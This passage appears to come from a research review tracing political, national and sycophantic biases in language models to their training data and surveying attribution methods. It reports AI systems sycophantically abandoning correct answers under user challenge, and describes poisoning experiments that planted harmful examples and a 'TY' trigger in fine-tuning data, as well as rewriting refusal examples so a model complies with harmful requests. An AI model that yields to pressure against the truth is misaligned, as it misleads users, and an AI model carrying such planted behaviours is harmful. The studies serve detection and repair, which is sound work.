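Text of this kind is common in real training data. In the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public corpus, 1.64% of documents shared long passages with articles that the state had scripted or selected, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. The share reached 24% among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions.

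These results are compatible with Qwen's neutral base score. State media write constantly about whether China is a democracy, one of the subjects Waight and colleagues asked about, but not about a made-up airspace incident with Venezuela. The extra articles also most affected answers in Chinese, while the main figures for Qwen come from English.

Bladon and Bent's data contain a hint of the same effect. All seven base models were more favourable to China in Chinese than in English, by 0.32 on average. If language made no difference, the probability of all seven shifting in the same direction would be only 0.016. Mistral's and GLM's base scores are doubtful, but the other five models all shifted towards China. The chat models' shifts were not reliably larger than the base models'. Part of the effect of asking in Chinese therefore probably comes from pretraining, even if Qwen's lean in English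 does not.

Refusals seem to depend more on the developer than on the language of the question. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models. When they asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused 10% to 60% of the time and the other five less than 3%. Asking in English reduced refusals, but by much less than the gap between Chinese and foreign models. If censored Chinese training text were the main cause, the language of the question should have mattered more. Chinese rules that took effect in August 2023 require companies to restrict political content, and the model with the 10% rate, ChatGLM, was the only one of the four released before then. Pan and Xu caution that their study is observational. ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain its lower rate.

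In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, then rate how favourable each description was. The ratings varied with both the language and the developer's region. A developer's region affects both the training text and the rules applied later, and the researchers couldn't separate these influences by studying finished models alone.

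### Left and right in base models and assistants

*Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn, Sen and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest comparison of left–right slant in base models and assistants. The researchers took 89 statements from the World Values Survey and the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz. They wrote three versions of each, one with its politics reversed, and combined these with ten ways of asking for a response. Eleven models produced 88,110 answers. To score each model, the researchers took its rate of agreement minus its rate of disagreement with right-wing statements, subtracted the same figure for left-wing statements, and halved the result. The scale runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right), and a model that agrees with everything scores zero.

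The base models of all three open families, Llama, Falcon and Mistral, scored around zero, and their instruction-tuned versions were further left. GPT-3.5 leaned clearly left and GPT-4 was close to the centre. But the base models' scores were unstable, and an average near zero can hide swings in both directions. For example, the base version of Llama 2 7B scored moderately left when asked to "give your opinion" and strongly right when asked to "please respond".

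In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gives examples of such swings. Tam had the base and assistant versions of Llama 3.1 8B continue 84 sentence openings. The base model continued "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege", but wrote that Medicare for All would "be a disaster for the American people". The assistant described the debate or the policy and took no side. On this evidence, the base model has no single political position, and post-training made its answers more balanced.

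Tam suggests that the left lean in other studies may come from forcing models to agree or disagree, which rules out a balanced answer. That can't be the whole explanation, because Faulborn and colleagues let the models write freely under nine of their ten instructions. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, also found a left lean in January 2025 on three measures of generated text, including policy recommendations and descriptions of public figures.

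Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) looked for political slant in the training text. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, they used language models to classify sampled documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset. For Olmo 3, the ratio was 1.8 to 1 in the main pretraining corpus, 6.3 to 1 in the supervised fine-tuning data and 4.5 to 1 in the preference data.

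The researchers then compared the text's stance on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, with the models' answers. The base version of Olmo 3 already leaned the same way as its later versions. The base version's stances correlated at 0.92 with those in its main pretraining corpus, and after supervised fine-tuning, the model's stances correlated at 0.96 with those in the fine-tuning data.

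Ceron and colleagues conclude that a model's stances already match those in its data after pretraining, though they don't claim that one causes the other. With only eight issues, the correlations can't show which text mattered. The stances in the four pretraining datasets correlated with one another at 0.96 on average, so a model trained on any of them would appear to match the rest. Olmo 3's base version was also trained on instructions during mid-training, so its lean may not come from the web. Pythia, which was trained on an older corpus, had a statistically insignificant correlation of 0.66, but it gave many unusable answers.

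### Reward models and truthfulness

Part of the shift to the left may come from reward models. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, collected 13,855 pairs of statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic. Three public reward models trained on ordinary preference data all gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The reward formula implies that this gap would push an assistant to the left, but the researchers did not train any assistants.

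They then trained reward models on facts instead of preferences, starting from Pythia base models of three sizes. They used four datasets of true and false answers, such as answers to science questions, with explicitly political examples removed. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, the left-leaning statements still scored higher. The gap usually grew with model size.

The lean may arise because false answers and right-leaning statements share some feature of style, such as more negations. Fulay and colleagues tested this with a simple model that counted sequences of up to three words. It reproduced the lean on only one of the four datasets, so the cause is still unknown. Pythia's pretraining text may associate left-leaning statements with factual writing, and training on truthfulness could then reward that association. GPT-3.5, which leaned left in Faulborn and colleagues'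 test, wrote the political statements and may have made the left-leaning ones more convincing.

The leftward lean was strong on topics such as climate and labour unions, but on taxation both kinds of reward model preferred the right-leaning statements.

### The argument that alignment goals lean left

Hagendorff (2025) argues in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* that a left lean follows from the goals of alignment, which are to make models helpful, harmless and honest. In practice, harmlessness means avoiding hate speech, exclusion and discrimination, which are central concerns of progressive politics. Honesty means following the evidence and expert consensus, which on climate change and vaccines contradicts claims more common on the far right. Developers' guidelines don't mention loyalty, authority or sanctity, which matter more to conservatives.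 Hagendorff concludes that a harmless and honest model must lean left, and that researchers who treat the lean as a defect are in effect arguing against alignment.

He is right that some of what tests count as a lean isn't a bias. A model that reports the evidence on vaccines has a good reason for its answer, even if one party dislikes it. But evidence can't settle every question, and training a model to be harmless doesn't settle many of the rest. Both sides of the abortion debate say they are preventing harm, so someone has to decide whose harm counts. Fulay and colleagues' result on taxation also fits poorly with his argument, since reward models trained only on truthfulness scored the right-leaning position higher.

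Developers can also instruct a model to be even-handed. Harrison (2025) describes a study by Andrew Hall of Stanford and two coauthors in which users saw a left slant in some of the most popular models. A small change to the prompt made many models more neutral, and more users trusted the result. The prompt doesn't alter the model's training, so a model trained on these goals can still give balanced answers. Hagendorff accepts that developers can approximate neutrality, but objects that it can mean treating false or harmful positions as equal to others. This objection is a reason not to want neutrality, but it doesn't show that a lean is inevitable.

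If he is right, the lean comes from the developers' choice of goals, and different raters following the same guidelines wouldn't remove it.

### How far current models lean

In 2026 the Washington Post reported that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers to political questions. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, describes a rerun of the test with different prompts. The Post's instructions had limited answers to 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level and called the answer an essay. Some of the Post's questions, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for resources, also treated fringe positions as the right-wing view. The table shows how often each model gave only left-leaning arguments.

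| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| As the Post reported it | 80% | 43% |
| Without the word limit | 62% | 17% |
| Without any of the instructions | 34% | 9% |
| Also without fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

A model can present both sides and still favour one. In the last version of the test, 73% of GPT-5.5's answers favoured the left at least slightly, compared with 29% of Claude's. Most of these preferences were mild, and only 11% of GPT-5.5's answers took a solidly left-wing position overall. Two other models from the same companies, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, judged the answers, and they may share some of the lean.

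*Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) summarizes earlier research in a way that fits this result: the left lean is real, but early tests exaggerated it. This result also weakens Hagendorff's claim that the lean is inevitable, because one model leaned much less than the other even though both companies train their models to be honest and avoid harm.

None of these scores measures how the models affect users. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), from CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, describes an experiment in early 2024 in which talking about politics with several models made people of all political orientations more likely to say they would vote for Biden.

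The LessWrong post also suggests a possible cause involving both stages of training. Online, racist abuse often appears alongside praise for Donald Trump and links to mainstream conservative sites. Training a model to avoid the abuse may therefore also make it less likely to express ordinary conservative views. Nobody has tested this, but if it's true, changing either the web text or the safety training would reduce the lean.

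### Why the studies disagree

These findings seem to conflict with those of Yahia and colleagues and of Itzhak and colleagues, who found that pretraining mattered more. The table compares the main studies.

| Study | Bias | Measure | Where the bias seems to come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahia and colleagues | Social stereotypes | Sentence likelihood | Pretraining |
| Itzhak and colleagues | Errors of reasoning | Answers to paired prompts | Mostly pretraining |
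| Ceron and colleagues | Left–right slant | Agreement with statements | Already present after pretraining |
| Waight and colleagues | Favouring a government | Free answers | Added pretraining text |
| Bladon and Bent | National slant | Forced choice | Post-training |
| Faulborn and colleagues | Left–right slant | Mostly free answers | Post-training |
| Gupta and colleagues | Following misleading cues | Multiple choice | Post-training |

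Some of the difference comes from the kind of bias. Stereotypes run through many kinds of writing, but political writing includes both sides. A model that predicts text well must be able to continue either side, as Tam's base model did. An assistant usually answers in one voice, which it acquires in post-training. Post-training is therefore likely to matter more for opinions than for stereotypes, and findings about the two don't contradict each other.

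The measures also differ in whether a base model has to follow a question. Forced choices and opinion surveys require this, but comparing the likelihood of two sentences doesn't. This makes stereotypes easier to detect in base models than opinions. Researchers could check for missed opinions by comparing the probabilities a base model assigns to "China's action was justified" and to the same sentence about China's opponent.

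Itzhak and colleagues compared fine-tuned models that shared a base. Bladon and Bent only compared each model before and after post-training, so their data can't show whether post-training created a bias or exposed a latent one.

Model size could also matter, but the evidence is limited. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) gave seven open models the questions from a German voting-advice tool. On a scale where 0% is the centre of the party spectrum and 100% is the leftmost party, models with 7 or 8 billion weights averaged 9% to the left, compared with 14% for those with 32 billion and 22% for the largest. Faulborn and colleagues found little effect of size among open models with up to 40 billion weights. Exler and colleagues suspect that the training data is responsible, but they didn't compare base models with assistants. Most studies that made this comparison used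 models with fewer than 15 billion weights. Larger base models should follow questions better, so testing them would help show whether base models' neutrality is genuine.

The two studies still disagree about whether models lean politically before post-training. Faulborn and colleagues found base models near the centre, while Ceron and colleagues found that most of theirs leaned left. The gap is smaller than it looks, because the correlation between a model's stances and its training text doesn't measure how strong those stances are. It would stay the same if post-training made every stance ten times stronger. Both teams also found that base models gave weak or inconsistent answers. The two sets of models differ too much to settle the disagreement.

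The more important disagreement is over whether post-training creates a national slant or brings out one the model learned in pretraining. Someone could test this by fine-tuning the base version of Qwen 2.5 on public instruction data from outside China, such as Tulu 2. If the resulting assistant favoured China about as strongly as Alibaba's assistant does, the slant would have come from the base model. If it stayed neutral while answering questions competently, the slant would have come from Alibaba's post-training.

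## Methods for tracing a behaviour to its training examples

Knowing that Qwen's lean towards China came from Alibaba's post-training would not show which examples caused it. The direct way to find out is to delete an example, retrain the model and see whether the lean shrinks.

Even if a training run took one minute, retraining the model without each of a billion documents in turn would take about 1,900 years. The results would also be hard to interpret, because removing one document usually changes a model less than changing the random seed does. And if a thousand articles repeat the same stereotype, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, even though together they are the source of the bias. Researchers therefore use retraining only to test large groups of examples, and estimate the effect of single ones.

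### Influence functions

The best-known estimate is the influence function, which comes from the statistics of the 1970s. Koh and Liang adapted it to neural networks in 2017. For a training example z and a query q, such as a prompt with a biased answer, the score is

∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here L is the loss, which is high when the model gives a text a low probability. Dividing the score by the number of training examples gives the estimated rise in the query's loss if z were removed. A positive score therefore means that z made the biased answer more likely. The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

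- ∇L(z), the gradient on the training example, is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make the loss on z rise fastest. Training pushed the weights the other way, and removing z ends that push.
- H⁻¹ is the inverse of the curvature, which measures how sharply the average loss rises as the weights move. In steep directions the other examples hold the weights in place, so removing z moves them little. In flat directions they move further.
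- ∇L(q), the gradient on the query, converts the movement of the weights into a change in the query's loss.

A toy model with a single weight θ shows the arithmetic. Its training data are the numbers 0, 0, 1, 1 and 8, and its loss on a number x is ½(x − θ)², so training sets θ to the mean, 2. The gradient on the 8 is 2 − 8 = −6 and the curvature is 1, so the estimated shift in θ from removing the 8 is −6/5 = −1.2. The true shift is −1.5, because the mean of the other four numbers is 0.5. The estimate falls short because it extrapolates in a straight line from the effect of giving the 8 slightly less weight. The exact calculation divides −6 by 4, the number of examples left, instead of 5, a difference that would be negligible with a million examples.

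Now suppose the query is how well the model predicts a 7. The gradient on the query is 2 − 7 = −5, so the formula predicts that the loss will rise by (−5 × −6)/5 = 6. It actually rises by 8.625, from 12.5 to 21.125. The error is larger because the query's loss is curved too.

The formula assumes that a model's weights sit at the lowest point of the loss and that the loss curves upwards from there. The toy model meets both assumptions, but large networks usually violate them, as Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) explain in *Under the Influence*. Developers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and in some directions the loss is flat or curves downwards, so H may have no usable inverse. The standard repairs make H invertible, but the formula then estimates something other than the effect of removing an example.

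Size is another obstacle. For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Sindlinger and colleagues tested three ways around this, all of which compress the gradients first:

- Gradient similarity leaves out the curvature and scores a training example by how closely its gradient points in the same direction as the query's.
- TrackStar estimates the curvature from how the compressed gradients vary together across examples.
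- K-FAC builds the curvature of each layer from two much smaller matrices. In theory it comes closest to the true H.

Other methods don't assume that training reached a minimum. They follow an example's effect through the recorded training run, step by step. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) checked such estimates by replaying runs with one example left out of one update. They found that existing methods assume plain gradient descent, whereas developers almost always use the AdamW optimizer, which averages past gradients and scales the step for each weight separately. Accounting for AdamW raised the rank correlation between estimated and true effects from 0.37–0.48 to 0.73–0.84 for GPT-2, and from 0.16–0.33 to 0.28–0.67 for Llama 3.2 1B.

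The estimates were best at low learning rates. In small image classifiers, they also got worse the more training followed the example. If the same is true of language models, stereotypes would be harder to trace, since Yahia and colleagues found that these form early in pretraining. Almost all of the training would come after the examples that taught them.

### Do the scores find the right text?

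Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions on pretraining data in cases where retraining could establish the right answer. They chose a property, such as a grammatical pattern, and removed every sentence they could find that had it. They trained one model on the full corpus and another on the filtered one. They used GPT-2-type models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens.

The test for each pattern used pairs of sentences, one correct and one incorrect, such as "I'm not playing anymore" and "I'm playing anymore". A pair was kept only if the full model preferred the correct sentence and the filtered model didn't, which indicates that the full model had learned the pattern from the removed text. In the largest model, filtering cut accuracy on pairs like the "anymore" example from 86% to 54%, close to guessing. The last step was to rank training sentences by their influence on the correct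 sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one, and count how many of the top ten had the property. The table compares the best results with BM25, a standard keyword search that gives rare words more weight.

| Property | Share of top ten with the property | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there are" | Up to 86% | Lower |
| Word order in questions | Up to 51% | About the same |
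| Words such as "anymore" that need a negative | Up to 51% | Lower |
| "Himself" and "herself" | Up to 30% | 100% |
| Facts, mixed public-domain corpus | Up to 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | Up to 26% | Lower |

K-FAC did best on grammar, TrackStar did best on facts, and gradient similarity was the weakest. Keyword search found the reflexives perfectly because the two sentences in each pair differ in exactly the word to search for. The same subtraction hurt keyword search on facts. In the pair "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", only the country differs, so the search returns any sentence about France. Keyword search improved substantially when the researchers ranked by the correct sentence alone. Earlier studies had also found it better than influence methods at retrieving text that states a fact.

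Facts were hard to isolate. Removing the sentences that linked the two halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, only lowered the Wikipedia model's share of known facts from 20.5% to 17.3%. Of the 3,221 facts with enough support in Wikipedia, only 261 passed the retraining check. Even for these, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned just one half of the fact, and 19% mentioned both. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers think these scored highly because scaling all gradients to the same length gives a single name in a very short text too much weight.

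The other sentences aren't necessarily mistakes. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a parallel study by Dai and colleagues, who deleted the highest-scoring sentences that lacked the grammatical pattern. Accuracy fell more than when they deleted random sentences, so some of this text had taught the pattern indirectly. The recovery rates may therefore understate how good the scores are. They also suggest that a search for the source of a stereotype will find a lot of text that never states it, and that someone will have to separate the text that taught it indirectly from irrelevant text.

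Subtracting the influence on the incorrect sentence was essential for two of the four grammatical patterns. Stereotype tests already come in pairs, such as the one about lazy and diligent Italians, so the same method could work for them, but a freely written political answer has no obvious counterpart whose influence could be subtracted.

### Agreement between methods

If several methods picked out the same examples, that would be some reason to trust them even without retraining. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models. The methods fall into four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings from a separate model, and shared words.

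One test used one method's scores to predict which of two training examples another method would score higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods came from the same family. Between families, it passed 65% only when one method used shared words and the other used embeddings. Across whole datasets, the rankings from gradients and from embeddings were almost unrelated.

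Schoenegger and Roth didn't retrain any models without the top examples, so their results can't show which family of methods is right. But the choice of method clearly has a large effect on which examples an investigator will blame. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick the method that gives the answer they want. An auditor could reduce this risk by committing to a method before seeing any scores.

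### What happens when developers edit the top-scored data

If a developer has found the source of a bias, removing that source should reduce the bias. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested this for abstention, which means declining to answer questions that have no reliable answer. They used a variant of K-FAC to rank the supervised fine-tuning data of four open models (1 to 7 billion weights) by its influence on abstention. They then changed 2.5% of the data, taken from the top or the bottom of the ranking, and retrained each model.

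Deleting these examples or counting them twice had weak, unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and did not reliably work better than doing the same to random examples. Rewriting their answers worked much better. Replacing the answers with refusals made the model abstain more often, and replacing them with confident answers made it abstain less often. Both effects were larger than those of rewriting random examples.

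They saw a similar pattern when they repeated the experiment on refusals of harmful requests in OLMo 2 7B. On HarmBench, where a higher score means safer behaviour, the unedited model scored 0.841. Deleting the examples that supposedly taught refusal lowered the score to 0.825. Rewriting the responses in those examples to comply with the requests lowered it to 0.416, compared with 0.631 for rewriting random examples. On harmful prompts from another test, WildJailbreak, the scores were similar, at 0.334 for rewriting the supposed refusal examples and 0.346 for rewriting random ones.

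Luo and colleagues see this as evidence that the scores identify good places to intervene, which seems fair, but it is much weaker evidence that the scores identify a source. Rewriting examples adds content that was never in the data, so it is a cure in the sense used earlier. Deleting examples tests whether they are the source, and this mostly failed to remove the behaviour. The remaining 97.5% of the data may have taught the model the same behaviour, in which case the source was never confined to a small set of examples.

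Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, argue that removing a document, changing its weight and replacing part of the corpus are different counterfactuals, so an estimate of the effect of one doesn't justify doing another. As an example, they cite a 2025 experiment in which Coalson and colleagues traced toxic output in a small Pythia model to its pretraining documents. Dropping the top-scored 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half of them reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting text.

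The document scores had mixed toxic passages with ordinary function words and unusual tokens in harmless text. When Coalson and colleagues separated these and penalized only about 2% of tokens during pretraining, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10 with little loss of fluency. In this case the scores did contain information about the source, but whole documents were too coarse to pinpoint it. Toxic language is also fairly easy to locate in particular words, whereas it's less clear which tokens teach a model to prefer one country over another.

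### Text matching

Searching the training data for the words of a model's answer takes much less computation than methods that need gradients or retraining. The Allen Institute's OLMoTrace does this for Olmo models, showing word-for-word matches between an answer and the training text. This approach needs a complete and searchable corpus, which few developers publish.

Finding a phrase from a model's answer in its training data shows that the model could have copied it. It doesn't show that the model would have answered differently without that text. If a model calls Italians lazy, the matching documents may include articles that criticize the stereotype, and the documents that led the model to express such opinions may share no words with the answer.

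The problem is worse for post-training data, where examples often teach a manner of answering rather than a phrase. Schoenegger and Roth found that BM25 often treated examples as similar because they shared a prompt template. Gradients and embeddings more often grouped examples with the same kind of task or answer. The researchers conclude that shared words alone may be a weak basis for attribution in instruction tuning.

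### Attribution through internal representations

Some methods compare the model's internal activity on different examples. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) record the activations at the end of each training example's prompt and the gradient at the start of its answer, both at a single layer. The activations summarize how the model processed the prompt, and the gradient shows how the activations would have to change to make that answer more likely. The researchers join the two into one list of numbers and score each training example by how closely its list matches that of the unwanted answer.

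They tested the method by mixing 250 harmful examples into 4,750 ordinary ones and fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on the result. The share of harmful answers rose from 0.5% with clean data to 100%, which confirms that the planted examples caused them. On average, 99.6% of the 100 examples the method scored highest were planted. The figure was 42.5% for a gradient method called LESS and 5.6% for a standard influence function, which is about what chance would give. In another test, the planted examples had a trigger, "TY", at the start of the prompt and a change in the sentiment of the answer. The method again found nearly all of them, while the others did little better than chance. It was also faster, taking 26 minutes for a fully fine-tuned 7-billion-weight model, compared with 140 hours for LESS.

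These results are impressive, but planted data is easy to trace because the harmful examples resemble one another and stand out from the rest. The researchers also knew that the behaviour came from a compact set of examples. They didn't test whether removing the top-scored examples and retraining would reduce a bias that had arisen on its own. The method also requires access to both the model's weights and its training data.

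### Screening preference data before training

A developer can also examine the data and predict what it will teach, rather than working backwards from a behaviour. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) did this in *Anatomy of Post-Training* for the preference pairs in Dolci, the post-training data for Olmo 3. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features, each ideally representing one recognizable concept.

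The procedure runs the chosen and rejected answers through the model and records which features are active in each. It then groups related features and looks for groups that are more active in one set of answers than in the other. For example, if features for flattery are more active in the chosen answers, the data probably rewards flattery. One version of the analysis looks for concepts across the whole dataset, and the other looks at what the data rewards for a particular kind of prompt.

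The researchers then trained a Llama 3.1 8B model on the pairs with DPO and measured how its answers had changed. The dataset-wide predictions explained about 90% of the variation in how much different features changed (R² of 0.9). Predictions for particular kinds of prompt explained 58%. Many of those kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data, so they had less effect on training.

The screen found pairs that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and the model's safety score did fall after DPO. The screen also predicted more sycophancy in conversations about speculative physics, and the trained model was more sycophantic in them. A developer could look for political or national slants in the same way and remove them from the reward before training.

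The method can only find concepts that the autoencoder represents, and someone has to interpret the features correctly. It works on groups of examples, so it can't identify which single pair mattered. It also examines only the preference data, so it would miss leanings that a reward model inherited from its pretraining, like those Christian and colleagues found.

The researchers planted traits in 5% of the data and tried to suppress them. Filtering out individual tokens was less reliable for broad traits such as overconfidence than for a habit of mentioning goblins. Training with a prompt that asked for the trait, or subtracting the trait's score from the reward, worked more consistently.

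### When the model writes its own training data

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from rollouts, which are its own attempts at a task. Each update changes the model that generates the next batch, so there is no fixed dataset to search. Removing one rollout therefore changes the later training data as well as the weights.

*RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) extended influence functions to cover both effects. The researchers tested the resulting scores on two simulated walking robots by retraining without groups of samples and measuring how well the scores predicted the results. The rank correlations were 0.19 and 0.22, against 0.06 and 0.14 for a method that ignores later training. Including the effect on later data added almost nothing, but the test covered only two rounds of training, so it gives little evidence of how such effects build up over thousands.

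Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tried to trace a behaviour planted in the language model Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Early in training, the model got a bonus reward for answering the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". Nautiyal deliberately concentrated the cause because earlier work had found sycophancy too diffuse to filter out. The behaviour did have a real source, since in a closely matched set-up, removing the rewarded rollouts and retraining lowered its rate by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing random rollouts had no effect.

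Gradient methods identified the steps at which the model was learning something, but not which rollouts it had learned the code word from. About 40% of the rollouts they ranked highest had received the bonus, compared with 9% by chance, but ranking by gradient size alone, without reference to the behaviour, did about as well. The training method compares several answers to the same prompt, and the model learns nothing when they all get the same reward. The bonus made the rewards differ, so the steps with bonuses had larger gradients.

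Scoring rollouts individually didn't give a stable result either. One test measured how often a method ranked a rollout with the code word above one without it, after adjusting for fluency. The scores across three training runs were 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. Repeating the second run with newly written answers gave 0.53. The only signal that was consistent across all three runs came from the gradient of the code word's own tokens. As in the toxicity experiment, the cause was easier to detect in a few tokens than in a whole text.

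The rollouts may also no longer exist. Nautiyal's logs contained only digital fingerprints of the original texts, so this part of the study had to use new answers from a saved checkpoint. Developers can avoid the problem by scoring rollouts during training. Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, compared each rollout's gradient with the gradient on a set of good answers and dropped the rollouts whose gradients pointed the other way. Models trained this way did better on most reasoning tests than models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. They did this to improve training, but a developer who kept the scores and the texts could search them later. The scoring requires good answers, which are easier to get in mathematics than for contested political questions.

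### What outsiders can do

Most people who want to know why a commercial model is biased can see neither its weights nor its training data. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked how much of this information is needed to trace a model's behaviour to its training examples. If the weights are secret but the training data is available, an outsider can train a substitute model on the same data and compute attribution scores using the substitute.

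Zhang and colleagues judged the substitutes by how well their scores predicted the effect of retraining the original model on different subsets of the data. For GPT-2, the rank correlation was 0.169 for an identical substitute, 0.165 for one with two-thirds as many weights, and 0.104 for one with only 3% as many. In image classifiers, a substitute with a different architecture did much worse, and training it to imitate the original's outputs didn't help much. An outsider therefore needs to know roughly how the original is built.

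Using the substitutes lowers the correlation only slightly, but it is low even with full access, at 0.17. In another test, scores from a GPT-2 that had never been trained on the dataset predicted the effects slightly better than scores from the version that had (0.18 against 0.16). The scores may depend more on general similarities between texts than on what a particular model learned.

These methods score training examples, so they can't be used without the training data. An outsider with a candidate text can try a membership inference attack, which estimates whether the text was in the training set, but a text can be in the training set without causing the bias. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish summaries of their training data. A summary can suggest which type of source to suspect, but it doesn't include the documents these methods need.

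Outsiders who have a model's weights but not its training data can compare the base model with the assistant built from it, as Bladon and Bent did, and trace a bias to a stage of training. Those who have neither can test a suspected cause on an open model, as Waight and colleagues did with Chinese state media and Llama 2. Such an experiment shows that a kind of text can produce a slant. To find out whether that text caused the slant in a closed model, someone with access to the model's training would have to remove the text and retrain.

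## Why biases from post-training are hard to trace

Outsiders often can't trace a bias because the training data is secret, but full access doesn't solve the problem. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) investigates the source of one form of sycophancy in Olmo 3, whose data and checkpoints are public. It identifies the training stage and component responsible, but not the specific examples.

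### A signal spread across the whole dataset

The researchers used 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions that every model in the study could answer correctly. After each correct answer, they challenged the model with one of 11 replies, such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again." The 7-billion-weight version of Olmo 3 abandoned its correct answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after preference training with DPO. The final reinforcement learning stage barely changed the rate.

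The DPO data has about 260,000 pairs. In 125,000 of them, Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one, on the theory that a student model can learn from the difference in quality. In another 125,000, GPT-4.1 picked the better and worse answers from a pool of 23 models. The sycophancy rate was 21% after training on the pairs GPT-4.1 judged alone, and 35% (38% in the paper's appendix) after training on the Qwen pairs.

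No example in the data resembles the behaviour. Only 4% of the pairs are conversations with more than one turn. The user corrects a fact in only 11 pairs, and both answers in those pairs comply with a reasonable request. The labels don't favour agreement in general either. A judge model classified 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones as endorsing the user's stance. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false belief, it was the chosen answer just 10.6% of the time. So this case doesn't fit Shapira and colleagues' explanation that labels favour agreement, which creates a reward gap.

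Blank and colleagues suggest that the sycophancy came from the difference between the two teachers, the models that wrote the answers. Qwen3-32B gave in to 13.6% of the challenges and Qwen3-0.6B to 0.6%. When one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one, the reward that best fits the labels is

log [ p_C(y) / p_R(y) ]

where p_C(y) and p_R(y) are the probabilities that the chosen and rejected teachers give to answer y. DPO then pushes the student towards whatever the first teacher does more often than the second. On this account, the student extends the difference to challenges that its training data hardly contains. Fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone raised the rate only to 21%, whereas six other methods that contrast chosen and rejected answers raised it at least as much as DPO. This suggests that the contrast between the answers matters more than the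 chosen answers themselves.

The best evidence is that the sycophancy rate fell from 35% to 0.6%, well below its level before DPO, when the researchers kept the same pairs but reversed the labels. The text was identical in both runs, so the choice of which teacher to prefer is a source of the sycophancy in the counterfactual sense.

It's less certain which difference between the teachers matters. The researchers trained students on other pairs of teachers from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. The log of the ratio between the teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. But six of the 16 pairings in the published results include Qwen3-0.6B, whose rate is so close to zero that it produces extreme ratios. For the other ten, the log ratio explains only about 20% of the variation.

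Size could be part of the explanation, since larger models tended to be more sycophantic. The smaller teacher was more sycophantic in two cases, but their results conflict. With the OLMo 2 teachers, the student was more sycophantic when the smaller model wrote the chosen answers (18% against 12%), which fits the researchers' account. With the 4- and 14-billion-weight Qwen teachers, whose sycophancy rates were close, the student was much more sycophantic when the larger model wrote them (24.5% against 6.6%).

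After finding the component, Blank and colleagues looked for the pairs responsible. For each pair, they compared the change DPO had made to the model's activations with the difference in activations between the chosen and rejected answers. In earlier work by other researchers, removing the 30,000 pairs this method ranked highest had reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63%, but here removing as many as 60,000 had little effect. Another method scored pairs by how well their labels fitted an instruction to yield to social pressure. Training on its top 25,000 pairs made student models barely more sycophantic than training on 25,000 random ones.

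The reason becomes clearer from what happened when the researchers trained on random samples of the pairs written by the two Qwen models.

| Random pairs used for DPO | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |

A random sample of 75,000 pairs produced about as much sycophancy as the full dataset, so each pair seems to contribute a little. As with the thousand articles that repeat one stereotype, deleting any one pair would have no measurable effect, even though the dataset as a whole is a source of the bias. A better attribution method would not solve this problem if no particular pairs are responsible.

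A developer could still fix the problem by changing the teachers. The preference data for Tülu 3, another open model, came from a varied pool of models, and its sycophancy rate fell from 11% to 7% during DPO. When Blank and colleagues repeated the training with the two Qwen models' answers to the same prompts, the rate rose to 27%.

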